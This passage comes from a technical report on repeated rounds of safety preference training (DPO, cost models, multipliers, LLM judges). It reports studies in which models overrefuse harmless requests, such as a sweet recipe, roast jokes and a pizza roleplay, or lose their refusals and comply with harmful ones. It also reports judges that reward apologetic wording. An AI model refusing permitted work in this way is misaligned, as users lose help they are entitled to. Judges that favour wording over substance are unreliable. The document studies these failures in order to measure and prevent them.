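The remedy is to relabel or remove only the pairs that the new rule affects. This requires a record of which version of the instructions annotators followed for each label. Removing whole rounds would also discard labels that are still correct, such as those marking detailed help with a murder as unsafe.

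The share of harmful answers in a cost model's training data also needs checking, because it affects the cost the model assigns to an ambiguous answer. A model trained on all three rounds from Dai and colleagues, in which about 30% of answers were harmful, would assign a cost of about −0.8, compared with −2.1 for one trained on the third round alone. Old labels can therefore make a cost model too strict about ambiguous answers from the current policy even if every label is correct, a problem reward models don't have.

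A team can correct the zero point without discarding the old harmful examples. If the reliability plot for the current policy's answers has its 50% point at +1 instead of 0, the team can subtract 1 from every cost without retraining. The team should then repeat the test on the fixed set of old harmful answers, because the shift also moves some of them closer to the safe side.

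## When DPO is repeated without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so any change in the pairs affects the policy without passing through a reward model. This matters most when both answers are refusals. A reward model can learn from such a pair which refusal people prefer, but DPO on the same pair can make the policy more likely to comply with the harmful request.

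### The loss and its gradient

DPO starts from the same goal as training with a KL penalty, which is to maximise

average r − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

Here β is the weight on the penalty, which earlier formulas wrote as λ. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, set out the steps from this goal to the DPO loss. The policy that maximises it gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

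where ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference policy, and Z makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / ref(y)) + β × log Z

Every policy therefore implies a reward for each answer, which depends on how much more probable training has made that answer. This is the policy's implicit reward. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards:

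m = β × log(π(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − β × log(π(rejected) / ref(rejected))

The Bradley-Terry loss is then −log σ(m), and its gradient is

−β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Each gradient descent step pushes the chosen answer's log probability up and the rejected answer's down with equal strength. The factor σ(−m), which scales this push, is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical, and shrinks as m grows. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, m returns to zero and the push starts again at half strength, even on pairs the policy already orders well.

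The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it still falls if both become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The gap also has to become very large before the gradient becomes small. With β at 0.1, an implied preference of 95% requires the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's to grow by a factor of about six trillion. A chosen answer that starts at 5% can become at most 20 times as probable, so nearly all of this change has to come from making the rejected answer less probable. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO's tendency to prioritise lowering the rejected answer's probability.

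For two similar refusals, this is far more than the evidence justifies. If people prefer one of them 55% of the time, the ratio should grow only about sevenfold. But a dataset with one label per pair records only which refusal won, so the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows.

### Who writes the answers and who labels them

Versions of DPO differ in where their pairs come from.

| | Who writes the answers | Time of labelling | Labeller |
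|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | People, other models or an old policy | Once, before training | People or models |
| Iterated | The policy from the last round | Between rounds | People or models |
| Online | The policy as it trains | Throughout training | In practice, a model |

Iterated and online DPO need new labels, which usually come from a reward model or judge. The reward model or judge picks the chosen answer in each pair but no longer scores the policy's answers during training. If it wrongly ranks a lecture above a short refusal, that error enters the training data as an ordinary preference pair.

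Some safety versions of DPO also use labels for individual answers. SafeDPO, as Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) describe it in *Suan*, swaps the two answers when the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and drops pairs in which both are unsafe. In the third round of data from Dai and colleagues, dropping those pairs would raise the share in which both answers are safe from 83% to 88%. SafeDPO also requires a wider gap between the answers when one is safe and the other is unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues show that the wider gap changes how strongly each pair counts but not the direction of its update, so it doesn't by itself solve the problem with pairs of refusals.

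### Two refusals and a harmful answer

Suppose both answers in a pair are refusals that open with "I can't help with that" and differ only afterwards. A language model's log probability for an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The shared opening adds the same amount to both sums, so its gradient cancels exactly and the pair doesn't directly reinforce the words that start a refusal. A pair with one refusal and one harmful answer usually diverges at the beginning, so its update favours the refusal's opening over the harmful answer's.

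The remaining effect is a push away from the rejected refusal, which moves probability from it to other answers. Suppose the policy has only three possible answers to a harmful prompt: the chosen refusal, the rejected refusal and a harmful answer. Each has a probability proportional to its own weight. One training step raises the log-weight of the chosen refusal by 1 and lowers that of the rejected refusal by 1, which multiplies the first weight by 2.72 and divides the second by 2.72. The harmful answer's weight doesn't change.

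| | Chosen refusal | Rejected refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal start | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| After the step | 25% | 57% | 18% |
| Equal start | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| After the step | 82% | 11% | 7% |

With the unequal start, the rejected refusal loses more weight than the chosen one gains, so the harmful answer's share of the total rises. For a step of this size, this happens whenever the rejected refusal was more than 2.72 times as probable as the chosen one, though for very small steps it only had to be more probable.

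Late rounds could easily produce such pairs. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". If labellers prefer a rarer, more considerate refusal, DPO lowers the probability of the refusal that the policy nearly always uses.

With three independent weights, the damage is temporary, and the harmful answer is back below 10% after three such steps. A real model computes all its answers with the same parameters, so the outcome can be worse. Suppose the model's one-word answers have fixed positions, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and training can only change their log-weights in proportion to those positions. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then requires a positive multiple of the positions. A multiple of 1 changes the log-weights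 by −2, −1 and +1. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the label requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, proved a general version of this and observed it in practice. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen answer. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to answers with the opposite meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

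Pairs can also affect one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one pair changes the probability of similar answers in other pairs, and suggests this may cause displacement. Refusals to different prompts often share most of their wording, so training against a refusal to one prompt could make refusals to others less likely.

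### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues then tested the effect on two models that had already had some safety training, as any team's model has after its first round. They had each model write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to other answers, and a small reward model broke ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals.

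| Refusal rate on training prompts | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts, even though refusal was the only training goal. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so a bad tie-breaking model doesn't explain the drop. Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, and when they trained only on pairs with no refusals. The drop therefore happened because the two answers in each pair were similar, whether or not they were safe.

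To find the harmful pairs, they derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). For each answer, they add up the model's internal representations at every token, giving one vector for the chosen answer and one for the rejected. The score is

CHES = (chosen · rejected) − (chosen · chosen)

where the dot is the inner product of two vectors. A high score means that the answers look alike to this particular model. Computing it takes a single pass over the data. To avoid favouring pairs by length, they used a length-normalised version for filtering.

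Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more caused refusals to fall again. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the chosen answer's probability also prevented the fall, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.

This is strong evidence that a round of DPO can undo earlier safety training. It comes from one round on small models with one set of prompts, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs when training on a large mixed dataset. DPO on safety data often has the opposite result. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF after ordinary instruction tuning. DPO and SafeDPO made the models much safer but also increased overrefusal and lowered the quality of their answers. In the model whose probabilities they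 plotted, the chosen answers still became less probable.

The starting point probably explains the difference. Cherednichenko and Klypa began with base models that had no safety training, and used a dataset with many pairs that contrast a safe answer with a harmful one. When training on these pairs makes a harmful answer less likely, the lost probability can reasonably go to refusals. A fall in the chosen answer's probability is therefore a reason to inspect the policy's answers, but we can't tell from it alone whether the policy has become too permissive or too strict.

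Changing β is an unreliable remedy. When Cherednichenko and Klypa varied it on Llama-3.1, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed at 0.01, and higher values didn't predictably keep the policy near the reference. Their own method adds a penalty whenever either answer's probability moves away from its reference value, which discourages both from falling together. It performed better in their tests, but they had tuned its settings for safety, helpfulness and compliance while leaving the other methods at their published defaults.

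### Using the policy as its own reward model

Because every policy has an implicit reward, a team could use the last round's policy to label the next round's pairs without training a reward model. Those labels may not stay accurate as the answers change.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares how accurately explicit reward models and the implicit rewards of DPO policies rank responses when both are trained on the same pairs. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in 95% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

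One of their tests closely resembles a new round. They kept the prompts from the same source but took the answers from another model, before and after it went through iterated DPO. The implicit reward again did worse. They then ran two iterations of DPO on Gemma-2B, using one kind of reward or the other to choose the pairs, and measured how often GPT-4 rated the policy's answers above its own reference answers, after correcting for length.

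| Labeller | First DPO policy | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The explicit model's advantage came almost entirely from the first iteration, and neither labeller added much in the second. Both had learned only from the original pairs, so this doesn't show what an explicit model would achieve with fresh labels.

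Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that an implicit reward can recognise good answers even when its underlying policy can't write them. In a puzzle about finding a route through a graph that visits every point once, the implicit reward recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, even though its policy couldn't write a single correct route. The difficulty of writing good answers therefore doesn't explain why implicit rewards perform poorly.

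The researchers' explanation is that an explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit reward depends more on the particular words. Raising the implicit reward of one answer may not raise the reward of another with the same meaning, and can even lower it. In tests with six models, implicit rewards were less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. Implicit rewards did as well as explicit models or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects.

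For safety rounds, the weakness with paraphrases is more worrying. A policy that learns to refuse in new words, or to put harmful details inside a cautious answer, changes the wording that an implicit reward relies on. A new category of harm may be more like a new subject, where the evidence doesn't favour explicit models. Lin, Seto and colleagues included Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but neither study focused on judgements of harm. A team should therefore compare both kinds of labeller on its own mixed pairs before choosing.

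### Whether the policy's own answers make safer training data

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that on-policy pairs gave the safest policies. The experiments on refusals, however, could suggest avoiding such pairs, since the policy's own answers are the ones that become alike. Razin, Malladi and colleagues found no displacement when they used SORRY-Bench's human-labelled answers from many different models.

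They trained six models with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, changing only how they built the pairs. The table shows attack success, the share of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o gave the model's answer the worst possible harm rating. In the first two columns, a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers. In the last column, the chosen answer always came from GPT-4o.

| Model | Own answers | Answers from 11 models | GPT-4o's answer over own |
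|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 30% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3% | 5% | 52% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27% | 30% | 66% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 39% | 66% |

The GPT-4o pairs did by far the worst, but they differ from the others in two ways. The chosen answers came from another model, and nobody checked whether they were better than the rejected ones. Even when the policy had already refused, its refusal became the rejected answer. These pairs resemble the three-answer example with the unequal start, since the policy rarely writes the chosen answer and often writes the rejected one.

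The middle column is a fairer comparison because the reward model picked those pairs too. On average, attack success was 14% with the model's own answers and 22% with the mixed pool. With 100 test requests, several of the individual differences could be due to chance. The ranking reverses on a cruder keyword-based count that Wang and colleagues also report, which averaged 54% with the model's own answers and 36% with the mixed pool. Some policies trained on their own answers apparently avoided harm without using stock refusal phrases.

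Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to how easily a simple classifier can tell chosen answers from rejected ones. GPT-4o's style is so distinctive that the policy can reduce the loss by learning that style instead of what makes an answer harmful. In a similar dataset with human-chosen answers, matching the answers' length, cleaning up their format or matching their relevance did not solve the problem. The safest policies came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. This fits the work on displacement, because pairs can be too similar to teach safe behavior, or can differ in ways unrelated to safety.

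On-policy pairs therefore seem most useful while the policy still produces both safe and harmful answers. Wang and colleagues started from models with only basic instruction and safety tuning, but most of the pairs that reduced refusals came from models that already refused most of the prompts. Each experiment covered one round, so any advantage on-policy data has in the first round may not last into the fourth.

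The side effects of training on refusals also depend on who wrote them. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, human-written examples caused excessive refusals and made the model forget other skills, while refusals the model wrote itself did neither. The report links the excessive refusals to the low probability the model gave to the human-written examples. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which trains models on their own answers written under a safety policy, similarly reports better safety with less overrefusal than other training methods.

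### Picking pairs from fifty answers

Zhang and colleagues describe in detail how to build on-policy safety pairs. The policy generates 50 answers to each prompt, and the reward and cost models from Dai and colleagues score them. The chosen answer is one with a low cost and a high reward, which usually rules out curt refusals. The rejected answer is the most harmful one. If none of the 50 is harmful, an unhelpful answer is rejected instead, and the pair trains the policy to refuse more helpfully.

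The baseline used human-labelled pairs from an existing dataset. The researchers measured the share of harmful answers after DPO, and again after further training on harmless instructions.

| Model | After DPO, existing pairs | After DPO, selected pairs | After further training, existing pairs | After further training, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75% | 71% |
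| Alpaca-7B | 66% | 58% | 87% | 84% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 3.5% | 49% | 46% |

The selected pairs helped two of the three models at first and all three after further training, but the gains were small compared with the safety that every model lost. Alpaca-7B had also written the existing pairs, so its result suggests that the selection rule has an effect separate from the source of the answers. The last two columns are the most important for a team running repeated rounds, because a round of training on harmless requests alone could erase much of what earlier safety rounds achieved.

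Sampling 50 answers per prompt can postpone the shortage of mixed pairs. At a harm rate of 2.45%, two random answers form a mixed pair at most about 5% of the time, but up to 71% of prompts would have at least one harmful answer among 50. The real share would be lower than 71% because harmful answers concentrate on certain prompts.

Choosing the extreme answer also magnifies the labeller's mistakes. If the cost model wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, then about 39% of prompts with 50 safe answers will have at least one flagged, and a flagged answer will become the rejected one. Such a pair could teach the policy to avoid a good response. People should therefore check a sample of the rejected answers, especially on prompts where the policy is nearly always safe.

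### Five cycles with a healthcare assistant

In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) followed four models through five training cycles on the same medical prompts. In each cycle, each model answered every prompt once, and a judge classified the answer as accepting, cautious or refusing. The researchers trained the model first with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and then with DPO. Whichever version scored better on a mix of safety and helpfulness went on to the next cycle.

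DPO requires pairs of answers, so the researchers told the original model to write a second answer with the opposite behaviour to the first. They didn't use the current model because it would increasingly refuse to write harmful answers. They discarded any new answer that the judge didn't classify as having the intended behaviour, which typically left only a fraction of the possible pairs.

The table shows how GPT-4o-mini judged the versions that went on to the next cycle. During training, the models judged their own answers. The first figure is a safety score from 0 to 1, and the second is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused or answered too cautiously.

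| Model | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.67, 19% | 0.65, 11% | 0.67, 7% | 0.76, 12% | 0.81, 22% |
| Llama-8B | 0.70, 19% | 0.72, 19% | 0.73, 17% | 0.75, 25% | 0.74, 28% |
| Meditron-8B | 0.78, 81% | 0.78, 78% | 0.82, 55% | 0.82, 57% | 0.82, 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59, 17% | 0.62, 14% | 0.59, 17% | 0.62, 22% | 0.62, 18% |

The safety score gives full credit for refusing any harmful prompt, and about 78% of the prompts were harmful, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.78. Meditron, a medical model, scored 0.78 after one cycle while refusing 81% of harmless prompts. Its safety score on the test set rose 42%, the largest gain the study reported, but its erroneous refusals also rose from 17% to 79%.

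Refusal rates didn't always rise with more cycles. Meditron's fell after the first cycle, Llama-3B's fell and then tripled, and Mistral's hardly changed. The design doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because every cycle also included KTO and the better version was kept. The results show that refusal rates can change direction between cycles, so measuring only the first and last would miss those changes.

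The labellers were less stable than the models. In the fifth cycle, Llama-8B's own labels put its rate of wrongly refusing harmless prompts at 74%, while GPT-4o-mini's labels put it at 28%. For Mistral, the figures were 0% and 18%. Nghiem and colleagues also trained a separate Llama-3B judge to imitate GPT-4o-mini, and it matched 86% of the verdicts on held-out examples. When this judge supervised Meditron, its labels showed wrongful refusals rising from 4% to 9% over the five cycles, while GPT-4o-mini's showed a rise from 32% to 46%. The judge's good average agreement with GPT-4o-mini at the start therefore didn't guarantee accurate labels for wrongful refusals, the error that mattered most.

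### Choosing pairs, labellers and a stopping point

The most direct protection against displacement is to require a minimum difference between the two answers, for example in their scores. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which uses DPO to help models rephrase negative thoughts, keeps a pair only if the scores differ by at least 0.5. That threshold is specific to the paper's scoring scale, so a safety team would have to set its own, ideally by checking how often people agree with the labeller at each score difference.

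The same work discards near-duplicates with a ROUGE-L score above 0.95, meaning they share nearly all the same words in the same order. This rule needs an exception for mixed pairs. A 100-word refusal and a copy with ten words of dangerous detail added would score about 0.952, so the filter would remove one of the most useful pairs in the round. The filter would also keep two refusals that mean the same thing in different words. Razin, Malladi and colleagues found that simple text overlap didn't predict which pairs caused displacement, while CHES did.

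A reasonable default is to keep every mixed pair with a reliable label, and to use pairs of refusals for DPO only if they have a low CHES score and people clearly prefer one of them. The remaining pairs can still train an explicit reward model, whose scores don't have to add up to 1, so lowering one refusal's score doesn't automatically raise a harmful answer's. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes treating ambiguous pairs as noisy evidence about what people want instead of fitting each one directly.

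In every round, the team needs to test the labeller again on answers from the current policy and measure its error rates separately for harmful and harmless prompts. If the labeller fails, the team can retrain an explicit reward model on labels from several rounds or have people label more pairs. The policy's implicit reward shouldn't be the only labeller, and at least one judge should stay outside the training loop so that the policy and its labeller can't drift together unnoticed.

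Nghiem and colleagues suggest stopping when gains stay below a small threshold for several cycles in a row. In their results, Llama-3B's safety score was flat for the first three cycles and then rose from 0.67 to 0.81, so a rule that allowed only two flat cycles would have ended training too early. Wrongful refusals tripled during the same rise, which a rule based on safety alone would not have detected.

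A better rule is to set limits on both harmful answers and wrongful refusals before the first round. The test set must be large enough to show when either limit is exceeded. With about 216 harmless prompts, roughly the number in the healthcare validation set, a refusal rate of 20% has a margin of error of about five points. Using 1,000 prompts would halve that margin. The team should pause if either limit is exceeded, or if sampled answers show refusals turning into compliance during DPO. It should also stop repeating the recipe when a round no longer yields enough pairs whose answers clearly differ, because more training on near-identical refusals can reverse earlier gains.

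## Checking whether repeated rounds cause overrefusal

If wrongful refusals rise from one round to the next, the rounds themselves may not be the cause. Between rounds, teams add safety data, rewrite labelling rules and tighten limits on harm, and any of these changes can make the model refuse more. Overrefusal can also appear when the data has barely changed, as it did in one of the best-described early cases.

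### Overrefusal without a shift in the data

Anthropic's early policy models recommended therapy to anyone slightly displeased and gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. Nearly all the harmlessness labels Bai and colleagues collected were for the starting model's answers, so safer answers from later rounds probably didn't cause these exaggerated replies.

Their explanation is that refusing is easy to learn. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably gets a very high score on a red-team prompt, and the policy only has to recognise that the request is harmful. Being helpful takes much more skill. This would explain why the policy's harmlessness scores were unusually high while its helpfulness scores were ordinary.

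More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this. Because crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer, conversations became more harmful as they went on, and after the first turn the data never showed what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps persuades the user to drop it.

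The balance between the two kinds of data also mattered. Preference models trained only on harmlessness comparisons usually preferred the less helpful answer, scoring much worse than chance on helpfulness. An uneven balance affected larger models less. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They partly solved the refusal problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. A team that adds safety labels every round but no helpfulness labels is therefore moving towards overrefusal, even if its policy's answers don't show it.

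### How a scoring error becomes a refusal

Dai and colleagues adjust the weight on cost, called the multiplier, during training. Writing it as λ, the policy in effect maximises

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

and after each training step the multiplier changes according to

log λ_new = log λ + α × λ × (mean cost − limit)

Here α is the step size, and the mean cost is a moving average of the cost model's scores. The multiplier rises when this average is above the limit and falls when it is below. The limit was −3 in the second and third rounds.

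Suppose the policy's true mean cost is −3.5, below the limit of −3, but the cost model overstates every cost by 1. With a step size of 0.04 and a multiplier that starts at 1, as in the third round, 25 updates give the following results if the policy doesn't change.

| | Correct costs | Costs overstated by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| Distance from the limit | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Multiplier after 25 updates | 0.66 | 1.97 |
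| Share of the weight on cost | 40% | 66% |

The multiplier has about doubled when it should have fallen to about two thirds. In practice, the policy would become safer until its measured average reached −3, when its true average would be −4. Overstating every cost by the same amount therefore has the same effect as setting a stricter limit. Going by the scores, the chance of an unsafe label would fall from about 5% to about 2%.

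A higher multiplier leads to a needless refusal only if the cost model also charges more for the useful answer than for the refusal. On the frozen-computer prompt, suppose that the useful answer has a reward of 2 and, because it contains the word "kill", a mistaken cost of 0.5. The refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. The refusal wins once the multiplier exceeds

(2 − (−1)) / (0.5 − (−3)) ≈ 0.86

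The policy learns to answer when the multiplier is 0.66 and to refuse when it is 1.97. If both responses had a cost of −3, no multiplier could make the refusal score higher.

This can happen even when the useful answer's cost is negative. Labellers comparing two harmless answers may well rank the refusal as less harmful, since the harmlessness ranking ignores usefulness. With costs of −1 for the useful answer and −4 for the refusal, and the same rewards as before, the break-even multiplier is 1. A team can calculate this break-even value for a few hundred borderline prompts before training the policy, then compare the results with the multipliers in its training logs. If the multiplier is usually above the break-even value, the scores favour refusal on those prompts.

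Later rounds could also increase refusals even when every score is correct, because a single multiplier applies to all prompts. Suppose 90% of the prompts produce answers with a cost of −4 and 10% are red-team prompts that produce answers with a cost of +3. The mean cost is −3.3, which satisfies the limit. If red-team prompts make up 20%, the mean rises to −2.6, which exceeds the limit, and the multiplier starts to climb for every prompt, including the one from the user with a frozen computer. This could have happened in Dai and colleagues' project, because they used the same prompt set to collect labels and to train the policy, and they added red-team prompts from the second round on.

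Their experiments with fixed weights support the general mechanism. They tried seven weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more pushed harmlessness too far at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier, which can fall once the policy is safe enough. The multiplier's protection against putting too much weight on harmlessness depends on the cost model's average estimate being right.

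### Three rounds that improved both safety and helpfulness

Dai and colleagues found that over repeated rounds, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% while helpfulness ratings rose. This is the main evidence that repeated rounds don't inevitably produce a useless policy.

| Gain in Elo rating, Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 | Human judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
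| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

Beaver-v3 beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness in about 89% of comparisons judged by people and about 80% of those judged by GPT-4. A policy that refused nearly everything would be very unlikely to win that often on ordinary requests.

But the test wasn't designed to detect overrefusal. Its prompts came from 14 categories of harm, existing datasets and red-teaming, and Dai and colleagues report no separate result for borderline prompts. On a harmful prompt, judges can reasonably rate a considerate refusal as more helpful than a careless answer, so the helpfulness rating could rise even if the policy began refusing more borderline prompts.

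The published examples are consistent with repeated rounds causing overrefusal. When a red-teamer asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed some, and Beaver-v3 refused because the idea contradicts equitable education. Dai and colleagues count Beaver-v2's answer as a successful attack, but a student preparing for a debate would probably call Beaver-v3's refusal an overrefusal. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v3 recommended mental health professionals and a crisis centre. That reply is much like the exaggerated ones from Anthropic's early policies, although the murder question gave more reason for concern.

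Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested the three released Beaver models on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 red-team prompts in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*. They describe the replies as often evasive or refusals. This is weak evidence about whether repeated rounds cause overrefusal, because the paper proposes a competing method and doesn't give a refusal rate for each Beaver version.

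Alpaca-7B and all three Beaver policies are public, so anyone can test them on the same borderline prompts. This would show whether refusals rose over the three rounds, but not why. Besides tightening the limit, Dai and colleagues quadrupled the multiplier's step size after the first round. They also reduced the weight on ordinary instruction data, which helps a policy keep its general skills, from 8 to 2 and then to 1. Any of these changes could increase refusals even if the preference data stayed the same.

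The few projects that tracked refusals over several versions don't show a steady rise. In the healthcare experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, wrongful refusals rose in some models and fell in others. In Meta's social chat models, the rate peaked midway through the project.

### More safety data in a single round

Meta's tests for Llama 2 show that adding more safety data can by itself raise false refusals. Meta trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, varying the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. With more safety data, the average safety score improved considerably and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

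Meta then used a classifier to count refusals on the ordinary helpfulness test set and on 210 borderline prompts. The refusal rate on both sets rose with the amount of safety data.

| False refusals | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.006% | 0.05% |
| Borderline prompts | 15% | 27% |

Refusals rose from one to eight on ordinary prompts and from about 32 to about 57 on borderline prompts. A team that measured only average helpfulness would have missed this increase, because ordinary prompts seldom trigger refusals.

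The refused prompts included requests for a recipe for Christmas crack, which is a sweet, and for a "bomb drink" for a party. When a user asked for spicy jokes for a comedy roast, the versions trained with up to 10% of the safety data supplied them. The version trained with 25% said it couldn't satisfy the request but offered some mild jokes, and the versions trained with more safety data refused.

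Meta's scores show how this can happen. The safety reward model gave 0.18 to the jokes from the version trained with 10% of the safety data and 0.93 to the refusal from the version trained with all of it. The helpfulness scores were 0.66 for the jokes and 0.38 for the refusal. In another example, the user asked the model to play someone with strong opinions about pizza and invited that character out for a slice. The version trained without safety data accepted, and the version trained with all of it declined to discuss pizza in a professional setting. The refusal scored 0.70 on safety, compared with 0.58 for the acceptance, but only 0.04 on helpfulness.

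This experiment didn't use a succession of policies, so repeated rounds can't explain the increase, though they could still add to it. If a team collects 10,000 safety pairs in every round and keeps all of them, its fourth round has four times as much safety data as its first. To separate the effect of quantity from the effect of changes in the answers, the team has to use the same amount of safety data in each round.

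Even the lowest refusal rate on borderline prompts was more than half the highest. Some of those refusals must have come from the helpfulness examples, the underlying model or mistakes by the refusal classifier, so a policy's refusal rate before safety training is an essential baseline.

### Labelling rules and missing prompts

Vague or overly broad labelling rules can produce overrefusal from the first round. For example, Dai and colleagues used 14 categories of harm, one of which covers controversial topics and politics. A labeller who applies that category strictly could mark a fair summary of two parties' tax plans as unsafe. The cost model would then learn to penalise political answers, and later rounds would keep training it to do so.

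*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite problem, instructions that give too little detail. Labellers then fall back on their own preferences, and the policy can become overcautious or judgemental. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some labellers who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Each of these replies looks responsible on its own, but a policy trained on many such labels could learn to answer any mention of distress with a phone number.

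Borderline prompts may also be missing from the data. Dai and colleagues had no separate group for them when they sorted their prompts. If a dataset contains almost no borderline prompts, nothing in training penalises a policy for refusing them. Held-out accuracy won't reveal the problem, because the held-out pairs have the same gap.

### Judges that favour an apology

Some models that label preference data reward the wording of a refusal itself. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judge models on answers to 576 safety prompts. They added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged. The two versions are equally harmful, so the judge should call a tie.

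The middle column below shows how often a judge called the apologetic copy safer, minus how often it called the original safer. The last column comes from a more realistic test, in which the judge compared answers from two different models. It shows how many percentage points one model's win rate changed when the researchers added the apology to all its answers.

| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate |
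|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

Most judges favoured the apology, but Command R was clearly biased against it. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant than smaller ones. Combining several judges improved robustness but didn't remove the bias.

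The bias seems specific to refusal wording. Adding a closing offer to help with something else, or using longer phrasing with the same meaning, changed win rates by at most about two points. The researchers didn't test warnings or disclaimers, so it's unclear whether judges also favour hedged answers. They also didn't test the altered answers on people, so the evidence about human labellers, such as the hotline example, is only suggestive.

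A judge that agrees with people can still have this bias. If most safe answers in a dataset begin with an apology, a judge can match the human labels by looking for apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily more robust.

Repeated rounds could make the problem worse, because an apology influenced the judge more when the two answers were otherwise alike. The bias cancels out when both answers are refusals that apologise. It does more damage when the policy gives the same useful answer twice to a borderline prompt but opens one with an apology. The judge prefers the apologetic version, so the next policy learns to apologise before answering. A policy that does this may soon start leaving out the answer.

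All of these judges came out in 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current models. A team can repeat the test on its own judge in an afternoon by adding an apology to several hundred harmless answers and counting how often the verdict changes. It should do this whenever it changes judges, since switching from GPT-4o to Command R, for example, would have reversed the bias.

### Measuring overrefusal in each round

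A policy has to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a single refusal rate isn't enough. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, use two:

overrefusal rate = refused harmless prompts / all harmless prompts

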